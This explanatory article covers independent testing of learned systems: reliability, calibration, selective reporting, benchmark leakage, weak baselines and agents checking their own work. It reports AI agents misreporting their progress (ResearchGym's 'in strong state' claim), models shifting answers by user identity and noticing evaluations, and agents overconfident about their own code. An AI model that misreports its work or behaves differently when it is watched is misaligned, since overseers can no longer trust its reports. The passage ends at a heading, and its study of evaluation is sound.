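# Independent testing of learned systems, with hardware and people in the loop

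## What is independent testing of a learned system?

Independent testing of a learned system measures how well the system works, using tests that neither the system nor its developers control. For example, one program built to drive a car through a J-turn (a stunt in which the car reverses at speed and spins 180 degrees) had a reported success rate of 90.11%. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) found that the program completed the turn in 18.7% of 1,152 simulated trials, which varied the weather, the starting state and the settings, all of which had been fixed during development.

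### Why reading the design is not enough

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, instead of from rules that somebody wrote. The developer picks a kind of program, a body of data or a practice environment, and an objective, which is a score for the training procedure to improve. The procedure then adjusts the program until the score looks good. In a large neural network, the procedure sets billions of numbers, and nobody chooses them individually.

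*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives expert systems as an example of earlier AI that was easier to understand, because they followed explicit rules that a reviewer could inspect. A modern language model can print a chain of reasoning, but that text may not match the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is right.

Inspection can still show where a system might fail. A reviewer who learns that a driving program practised only on dry asphalt knows to be suspicious of wet roads, but can't tell from the design what the car will do on one. The J-turn program, for example, produces output short enough to read, with a fixed command for each of five phases and the conditions for moving from one phase to the next. But reading it doesn't show whether the car will complete the turn, because that depends on tyres at the limit of their grip, where the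 usual vehicle models lose accuracy.

Ordinary safety analysis can also miss this kind of failure. The car industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards from hardware and software faults, and another, ISO 21448, for systems that perform badly without a fault. A learned controller that fails on a surface it never practised on falls under ISO 21448. A search for faults won't find the problem because nothing has broken, and the training score won't reveal it because training never covered that surface. Somebody has to test the system on that surface to find out how it performs.

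### Reliability and overconfidence

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required under stated operating conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers (the operating envelope), and evidence. Neither 90.11% nor 18.7% is the chance of success on a public road. The first figure covers only dry asphalt and a single starting state, and the second covers an even grid of conditions and settings, some of which a sensible developer would have avoided.

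The definition of failure needs as much care as the test conditions. Pan and colleagues say it has to cover unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorised actions or breaches of privacy, as well as wrong results. A program that detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably, so this should not count as a failure. Test evidence goes out of date when a new model, prompt or connected tool creates a new configuration, and the developer then has to retest whatever the change affects.

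Reliability differs from capability, which is roughly what a system can do at its best. An agent, as the term is used here, is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an average success rate can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. The paper measures consistency by running every task several times, computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 30, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task and scores about 0.16. A user can learn to work around the first agent's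 failures. Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Overconfidence is the amount by which claimed or predicted success exceeds actual success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. A system that reports 90% confidence on 100 tasks and succeeds on 70 is overconfident by 20 points. The subtraction is fair only if both numbers refer to the same tasks and conditions, which is easy to overlook when comparing a developer's headline figure with the results of someone else's test.

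Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. A well-calibrated system succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. A system can be poorly calibrated even if its average confidence equals its success rate. Suppose it reports 100% on fifty tasks and 40% on fifty others, and succeeds on 35 in each group. Its average confidence and success rate are both 70%, but its reports are 30 points too high in the first group and 30 points too low in the second. Researchers look for such errors with a calibration curve, which plots observed success against stated confidence. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence.

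A system can be well calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to check. For that it needs discrimination, meaning it reports higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. The invented systems below all succeed on 70 out of 100 tasks. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

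| System | Stated confidence | Successes | Overconfidence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% on every task | 70 | 20 points | 0.25 |
| B | 70% on every task | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on 60 tasks, 40% on the other 40 | 54 + 16 | 0 | 0.15 |

B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the failures. A person who checks only C's 40 low-confidence tasks will find 24 of the 30 failures, while checking 40 of B's tasks at random would find about 12.

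### Self-deception

An organisation deceives itself about a system when its members sincerely believe the system is reliable, but base that belief on evidence that they, or the system, have shaped in its favour. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, development teams "cannot be completely objective when reviewing their own work". The product is theirs, and it is uncomfortable to think they got it wrong, especially when the stakes are high. Hiring more people doesn't solve this, because they join the same team. The agency's best engineers worked on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, yet problems still surfaced well into operations.

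The word applies only loosely to a program, which has no reputation to protect and may or may not believe anything. But a program's output can show the same pattern of favourable reports with no measurement behind them, followed by further work that treats those reports as settled. *ResearchGym* (2026), a study of AI agents on research tasks, describes an agent that wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when the average score was about 17 and the existing method it had to beat scored 3,395. The agent had changed code and launched jobs without first running a basic check. When intermediate results are poor, such agents tend to attribute them to settings or short training time and continue with the same approach.

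### What makes a tester independent

Engineers had a working definition of independence long before learned systems became common. It comes from IEEE 1012, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it serves its purpose). The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. An annex to an earlier edition (IEEE, 2005) divided independence into three kinds, which NASA's current software assurance standard also uses.

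Technical independence means that the testers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools or, where a second simulator would cost too much, test the one they share with the developers for errors that could hide errors in the product. Managerial independence means that the testers belong to a separate organisation that chooses what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the testing budget, since they could otherwise withhold money from an unwelcome test.

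Real arrangements mix these. IEEE described five common forms and graded each of them.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | An outside organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
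| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking that the team follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form is the usual requirement where a software error could cost lives. It has a price. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a review of the Shuttle's software, the US Air Force reported that findings arrive later the further the testers sit from daily development. Embedded checkers are quick, but they feel the pressure of their colleagues and may approve a bad group decision without noticing. The same review has a neat case of the kinds coming apart. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle program, so it had managerial independence,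 but part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle program. (In AI the word "embedded" has taken on another sense. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a company with access like that of its senior staff.)

The J-turn study was only partly independent by this standard. Its test conditions came from outside the controller's training. It kept the 10-degree tolerance used in development for a completed turn, so that the two success rates could be compared. It also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding when the program hands back control, which the training score did not. But one of its three authors, Aliasghar Arab, had also co-written *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (2025), which introduced the controller. Such overlap can make a test too lenient, but that seems unlikely here because the success rate fell from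 90% to 19%.

IEEE's three kinds of independence all concern people and organisations, because conventional software cannot influence its own testing, but some learned systems can. An AI agent that writes code can also write or alter the tests for that code, which produces a self-authored test. The opposite is a sealed test, whose cases and scores the system can neither see nor change. Even a fully independent tester with an ample budget can still get a worthless result if the system could edit the test.

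A second set of terms classifies testers by their relation to the developer. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own product. In second-party testing, someone under contract to the developer does it, and in third-party testing, the tester is outside the developer's control. BSI, the British standards body, uses these terms for testing, inspection and certification in general, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI. The second parties Longpre (2025) named in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI's network of red-teamers, who are assigned to make a system fail. A third party can be any user, journalist or researcher who finds a flaw.

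This scale doesn't fully match IEEE's kinds of independence. A government institute has its own staff and public money, so it would rate well by IEEE's criteria. Longpre presumably counts it as a second party because it tests unreleased models only with the developer's cooperation. NASA has had the reverse problem with outside firms that some of its suppliers may choose and pay to check their software. NASA finds it harder to learn what such a firm discovered because the firm's contract is with the supplier. Knowing who pays, who picks the tests, and who sees the results first is therefore more informative than knowing the tester's label.

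First-party testing is still useful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability, found that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones and had better access to relevant material. It also recorded an industry argument that firms would assess themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. But NTIA judged self-assessments unlikely to be enough, since a firm may be more lenient with itself than an outsider would be. Longpre argues for outside testing based more on coverage than on bias. A general-purpose system serves about a billion people in dozens of languages, and no company's test team speaks all of them.

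### Hardware and people in the test

Tests also differ in how much of the real world they include. The cheapest tests run entirely in software. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the real computer, sensor or machine in a closed loop with a simulated environment. For example, a car's braking computer can be tested on a bench. A simulator calculates what the wheel sensors would register and sends those signals to the computer. The computer sends back a braking command, and the simulator calculates how the car would slow and what signals to send next, many times a second. The loop is closed because each command changes the signals that follow, which a replay of recorded data can't reproduce. Some authors also use the term for trials in which everything is physical, such as a real car on a track. Both kinds of test are relevant to the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a system's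 performance in simulation and in the physical world.

Human-in-the-loop evaluation is testing in which real people use, supervise or judge the system, so the result measures the people and the system together. Pan and colleagues illustrate why this combined test is needed with an example in which no component seems to have failed when each is examined separately. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing.

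The technician in that story is a user, and in a test with users, the tester measures the person along with the system. If trained technicians catch the error and novices don't, the system's reliability differs between the two groups, and the reported reliability depends on whom the tester recruits.

A person can instead judge the system's output, reading an answer or a piece of code and marking it right or wrong. A judge's mistake is a measurement error and doesn't change how well the system actually performs, so testers often have several judges mark the same item and compare their marks.

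In the remaining role, the person is part of the safety design, as a backup who can take over or review doubtful cases once the system is in service. Kaddour and colleagues describe one such scheme for AI-written code, in which people review the changes with low stated confidence and the rest go through automatically. They warn that the scheme becomes dangerous if the confidence figures are badly calibrated, and the invented systems in the earlier table illustrate the problem. With the cut-off at 50%, system A sends the reviewer nothing, and all 30 of its failures go through. System C sends 40 tasks, and 6 of its 30 failures go through if the reviewer catches the other 24. Only a test with real reviewers can establish whether they would catch all 24.

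## Why do developers overstate the reliability of their own systems?

A developer can overstate a system's reliability without faking results, through everyday decisions about which version to report and what to test it on. Each decision can look reasonable to the person making it.

### Reporting the best of many versions

Developers usually build many versions of a system and release the one with the highest score. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The scores will still vary by chance, typically by one standard error, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, a little under two standard errors above the true rate, or about 87%. On new tasks, the same version would average 80%.

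A longer test shrinks the error. With 1,000 tasks per version, the best of the 20 would score about 82%. If some versions really are better than others, the top scorer is probably one of them, and releasing it is sensible. But its score still overstates its reliability, because picking the top score favours versions that were lucky as well as good.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

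The researchers couldn't see how those 27 had scored, so they ran an experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists on internal measures, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so chance could explain even the larger gap, and a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from that chance. The experiment covered only two pairs of models, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes with the companies it criticises. But when scores depend partly on luck, a developer who can choose the highest is mathematically certain to gain on average.

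Developers also select among prompts, the instructions they give a model before each task. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had software search for good prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the winning prompt scored 1 to 3 points above a reference figure, the weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. Part of that excess may be a real advantage of the winner, but it was large enough to affect decisions. With random search on law questions, the winner's score correctly indicated whether the search had helped in only 15 of 44 comparisons, judged against the same reference. With a more sophisticated search method, it did so in 40 of 44.

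### Reusing the test, and training on it

Selection is harder to spot when it is spread over months. A team tests the system, changes something, tests it again on the same tasks and keeps whatever raised the score. After enough rounds, the system performs better on those tasks than on new ones.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of error on 2,047 datasets by running a correct procedure and a flawed one on the same data. The two were compared on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Choosing among models by their test scores added 0.040 to the reported AUC. Running a model from ten random starting points and reporting the best result added 0.045. Letting test data influence how the developer scales the inputs, a mistake that textbooks emphasise, added almost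 nothing. The typical dataset had about 1,900 rows, and the gain from picking the best starting point had vanished by 5,000 rows.

Reuse has distorted the results of large tests less than one might fear. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years when Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), collected new ones by closely following the original procedure. Every model's accuracy fell, probably because the new photographs were harder. Roth cites the drop, 11 to 14 points, as evidence of years of test reuse, but this is doubtful because the ranking of the models hardly changed and the newer models lost less accuracy than the older ones, although their developers had had more time to adapt to the old photographs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the overfitting from reuse in these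 experiments as "limited to non-existent".

The problem may recur when the developer is itself an AI agent. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines agents that propose changes to themselves and use one benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, to decide which to keep. When the agent kept the best of several candidates, nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Enlarging the benchmark from 2,000 to 10,000 tasks reduced the number of these false improvements only from 75 to 71, probably because the agent finds the large gains early and those that remain are no bigger than the noise in the scores.

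Leakage is a more direct fault, in which information from the test is used to build the system. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists 648 affected papers in 30 scientific fields as of its last update, in May 2024. In their 2022 paper of the same title, they counted 329 in 17 fields and called this a lower bound because most reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. The total can't be turned into an error rate because the reviews behind it chose their papers in different ways. One review in law found faults in 156 of 171 papers, and one in medicine found them in 3 of 15.

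Four papers on civil-war prediction in leading political science journals reported that complex learned models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four, errors that nobody could have caught by reading the papers alone. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

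Language models are especially prone to inflated test results, because their developers train them on huge collections of text that may include published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models with only their initial training can write out complete test questions, with options and answers, that appear nowhere in their input. It also cites audits in which, in 23% of its attempts, an agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, which its predecessor never did. The agent kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

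Training on questions similar to those in a test can raise a model's score even if no test questions are copied. Singh and colleagues trained one model without Chatbot Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On a separate test that closely tracks the Arena, the win rate was 23.5% without the Arena data and 49.9% with it, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. A company with many private versions of its models on the Arena site also collects more questions from the site's visitors.

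### Comparing against weak rivals

Developers often claim that a learned system improves on the existing method, called the baseline, for instance in speed or accuracy. A weak baseline exaggerates the improvement, though it doesn't change the new system's own score.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used learned programs to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. One common mistake was to time a fast, rough learned solver against a standard solver set to high accuracy. A standard solver can also run orders of magnitude faster at lower accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that the learned solver is faster at the same accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and the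 standard method did better in seven.

Weak baselines are also common in graph learning, which makes predictions from networks such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method was given a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had reported for it. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a paper counts even if only one of its scores is too low, and the software may sometimes match results from incompatible tests. The rate was lower for a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best known score.

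Developers sometimes leave a very simple alternative out of their comparisons. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically rewrite an AI agent's instructions over many rounds. In 27 cases where such a method had gained more than 3 points, adding a single sentence to the instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) covers 26 studies whose authors claimed to have built an AI system that was better at improving AI systems. Only 4 of the studies compared an earlier version with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget.

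Comparing a model with a simple baseline doesn't always settle whether the model is better, however. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) found that none of seven deep-learning models did better than deliberately simple methods at predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes. But a later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites newer comparisons in which such models do outperform simple methods on some measures, and it treats the question as open.

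### Testing under familiar conditions

The test data that are easiest to get are usually more of the same kind the developer trained on. The J-turn program's 90% success rate came from such a test, on the same dry asphalt used in training. The Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system, also did worse when outsiders tested it than its developer had reported.

Even a careful developer can overstate a system's reliability through the way they split the data. A standard method is to shuffle the records and hold back a random portion for testing. If the system will handle next year's cases, this test is too easy because it draws on the same period as the training data. Roth found that shuffling added an average of 0.023 to the AUC on datasets that changed over time, although only 14 datasets had verified dates.

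For language models, the wording of the questions is one of the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI systems when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. A developer who writes every test question in the same style could therefore get a reliability figure that doesn't apply to users who write differently.

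### Commercial pressure and familiarity

A company that tests its own product also wants to sell it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, and that competition leaves them less time to try to break it. It adds that internal test teams are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child.

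These arguments don't measure the size of the effect, which is hard to establish because a company that stops testing early never learns what further testing would have found. Familiarity probably also has a subtler effect. Someone who has worked with a system for months knows how to phrase requests so that the system can handle them, and may do this without noticing.

Researchers prefer good news even when they have no product to sell. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared learned solvers with standard ones. Of these, 76 reported a win for the learned solver and 4 reported a loss. Since most of the wins relied on weak baselines, many researchers probably got disappointing results and did not publish them.

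### Models that behave differently towards their makers

A system may also behave differently for its developer's staff than for ordinary users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's email address in the model's input, and the model may connect the address with someone in its training data. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this changes the model's answers.

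The researchers compiled a list of 280 users in four groups of 70. One group was well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers. Another paired the same employers with invented names, to separate the effect of the employer from that of the person. The remaining groups were celebrities from outside AI and fictional members of the US public, who served as the baseline. For each user, the researchers gave Claude the same set of about 100 items per task and changed only the identity. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In other tasks, it estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

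The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 1.4 percentage points and its estimated chance of solving the hard questions fell by 1.5 points. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, and it reasoned before answering in 4 percentage points more of the dilemma trials. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction. A few people had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion.

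The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have exposed the effect, because the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials in the main experiment.

This is weak evidence that such behaviour makes developers overconfident, since stated confidence shifted towards caution. It does suggest that a test run from a staff account may not represent what the public gets. The study measured answers to fixed prompts, not success at real work. The researchers also chose tasks and models that had shown an effect in a pilot, so the average effect over a wider range of tasks would presumably be smaller. They dropped the task of judging whether an AI system had cheated because it showed no effect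 in the pilot.

### What developers can do that outsiders can't

Developers have good reasons to test their own systems. They can test every version as they build it and fix a fault the same day, while an outsider often sees only the finished product. They also have better access. For example, Zhong and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning of the main Claude models they studied, while Anthropic controls the full version. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for deeper access, pointing out that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information.

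Auditors need more than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which few outside organizations could afford.

In-house testers sometimes publish findings that hurt their own company. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company would stop using a programming benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI staff had examined 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That finding is convenient for OpenAI, whose models were failing the tasks. But the staff also found that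 benchmark material had leaked into training, which makes high scores, including OpenAI's, less impressive.

NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends combining internal and independent evaluations. Internal assessments find risks early and, if the company shares them, give outside evaluators something to verify.

### What changes with an outside tester

Outside testers help most with two causes of overstatement, familiar test conditions and commercial pressure. They can choose roads, hospitals or users that the developer never tried, and they have no launch of their own that finding a fault would delay. Both advantages shrink if the developer pays for the test or picks its conditions. Testers can also grow used to the developer's ways over time. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls placing auditors alongside a company's employees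 "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Testers need expertise as well as independence to spot a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim could overturn seven results because they knew which standard solver suited each equation. A general testing firm might have accepted the developer's choice of baseline.

Selection can inflate scores just as much when outsiders run the test. The developers didn't run Chatbot Arena or cast its votes, but some could still test many versions there and hide the low scores. Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every score permanently and cap private versions, for example at three per company at a time. Another remedy is to test the chosen version again on new tasks, which in the example of the 20 versions would lower the expected score from 87% back to 80%.

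Reusing a test can also inflate scores, even if the developer never sees the questions. If an outside body runs the same secret tasks on every new version and reports the score each time, the developer can keep whatever changes raise it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo and Yeste, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which a test can become contaminated, and a private test set prevents only the direct one. Another occurs during the test, when, for example, an agent with web access could find the answers online. Outside testers therefore need a supply of new tasks and a record of what each system did during the test.

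An outside tester's identity can also affect how a model behaves. The well-known people in the Transluce study included 12 who work at dedicated safety or evaluation organisations. When the researchers repeated the experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest shift among all 280 identities was for an invented employee of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group. That result could be chance, given the number of identities tested, and the same name ranked only 37th on Claude. Testers can reduce the risk of a model reacting to their identity by using ordinary names and accounts.

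A disguise won't help if the test looks artificial. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators from Anthropic and two outside research organisations that it thought they were testing it. The evaluators called the exercise "somewhat clumsy".

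## How well do learned systems judge their own work?

Before paying for an outside tester, a developer can ask the system whether its work is right. This costs little, and an AI agent that writes a program often checks it unprompted and then reports on what it did.

A learned system's account of its own work can be wrong in three ways. Its stated confidence may not match its success rate (poor calibration), its checks may pass work that is wrong (failure to detect errors), or it may describe work that its own log shows it didn't do (false reporting). These faults can occur separately. For example, an agent that reports "I read 12 of the 40 files and found no problems" may have missed a serious bug, but the report is true if it did read 12 files.

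### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software and tests check whether the changes work. A typical task involves about 100 lines of code in four files. Three models attempted each task, and separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success. These copies could read and search the code but couldn't run it.

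Some copies saw only the task, some saw the work a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and some reviewed the finished change, called a patch. The table gives their average estimates. Some entries are the success rate plus the published overconfidence, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
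| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

After attempting the tasks, the three models were overconfident by 38, 55 and 34 percentage points. Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

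The models' estimates barely ranked good patches above bad ones, with an AUC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, against 0.5 for guessing. A user could correct a constant excess by subtracting it, but that would not improve the ranking.

Estimates made before the work did slightly better on this measure (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), even though the copies making them had less information. With 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch makes the reviewer focus more on how plausible it looks and less on how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. A copy that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the setting's exact internal name and had no documentation. A copy that saw the patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

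A drop in confidence midway through the work was not a useful sign that an attempt would fail. Claude's confidence fell on 97% of tasks and GPT's on 71%, by about the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. Claude's fell slightly further on the successes. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failing ones.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

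Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to search for bugs before giving an estimate. Another patch that failed was meant to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later step would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%.

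The instruction improved calibration for all three models. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success across confidence levels, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT, though, the instruction just lowered estimates by about the same amount for all patches, 11 points on good ones and 12 on bad ones. If a reviewer predicts that 73% of patches work and only 35% do, any across-the-board cut improves calibration, even if the reviewer finds no bugs. The researchers reduced GPT's error to 0.01 by rescaling its ordinary estimates with a standard statistical formula. A reviewer corrected this way resembles system B from the first section, which was well calibrated but unhelpful.

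Gemini and Claude both lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, as would be expected if they had found real bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The gap between bad and good patches is not statistically significant for either model, so this is only a promising sign.

Polling several models is a poor substitute. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and were right on only 13% of those. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

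### Do models favour their own work?

The reviewers in this experiment were copies of the model that had written the patch. Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models recognised their own writing and preferred it, sometimes when it was objectively worse. This preference could have caused the overconfidence, so the researchers ran a smaller test, with 25 patches per condition, in which GPT and Gemini judged each other's patches as well as their own.

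GPT's average estimate of success was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini's was 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. Both models gave GPT's patches higher estimates, which may have been partly justified because GPT had succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. All four averages were too high, so at least for these two models, using a competitor's model as the reviewer would not have eliminated the overconfidence.

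### Checks that run the program

A reviewer that can only read code is at a disadvantage compared with an agent at a command line, which can compile a program, run it and inspect the result. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models working this way. Each model attempted 89 tasks three times. Language models read the logs and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated the solution as it stood at that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether it was right when the agent checked it.

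The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. For 100 first solutions, the average rates give roughly the following results.

| First solution | Agent's check finds an error | Agent's check finds none | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| Right | 3 | 29 | 32 |

Luo and colleagues found that when an agent reported an error in its own work, the error was real 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

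The alarms were so trustworthy partly because most first solutions were wrong, which means an agent's alarms deserve more trust on hard tasks than on easy ones. GPT-5.5 got about half of its first solutions right, and 87% of its alarms were real. If 90 out of 100 first solutions had been right and the checks had kept the same error rates, they would have caught 6 of the 10 errors and raised about 8 false alarms. Most alarms would then have been false, while about 95% of passes would have been correct.

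A model's checks on its own work are most effective when something other than the model determines whether the work is correct. In one log, a model called GLM-5.2 wrote a formal mathematical proof and ran it through a compiler, which rejected it and identified the faulty line. The model corrected the line, and the proof compiled. Many tasks have no compiler that can determine whether the work is correct, so the agent must decide what to check and sometimes uses tests it has written itself.

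The agents fixed only 49.36% of the errors they detected, from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to 76% for GLM-5.2. Even so, the average success rate rose from 32% at the first complete solution to 57% at the end, so this stage is worthwhile. The stronger models weren't better at detecting errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions and Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, probably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to see.

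These percentages are less exact than their decimals suggest, because the three judge models got only 77% to 87% of the labels right on 20 logs with human-checked labels.

Training can improve how well a model checks and repairs its own work. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write the first solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger one's part. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% when it was trained on the stronger model's complete attempts. The smaller models' first solutions also got better, so better checking explains only part of the improvement.

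### Reports that contradict the log

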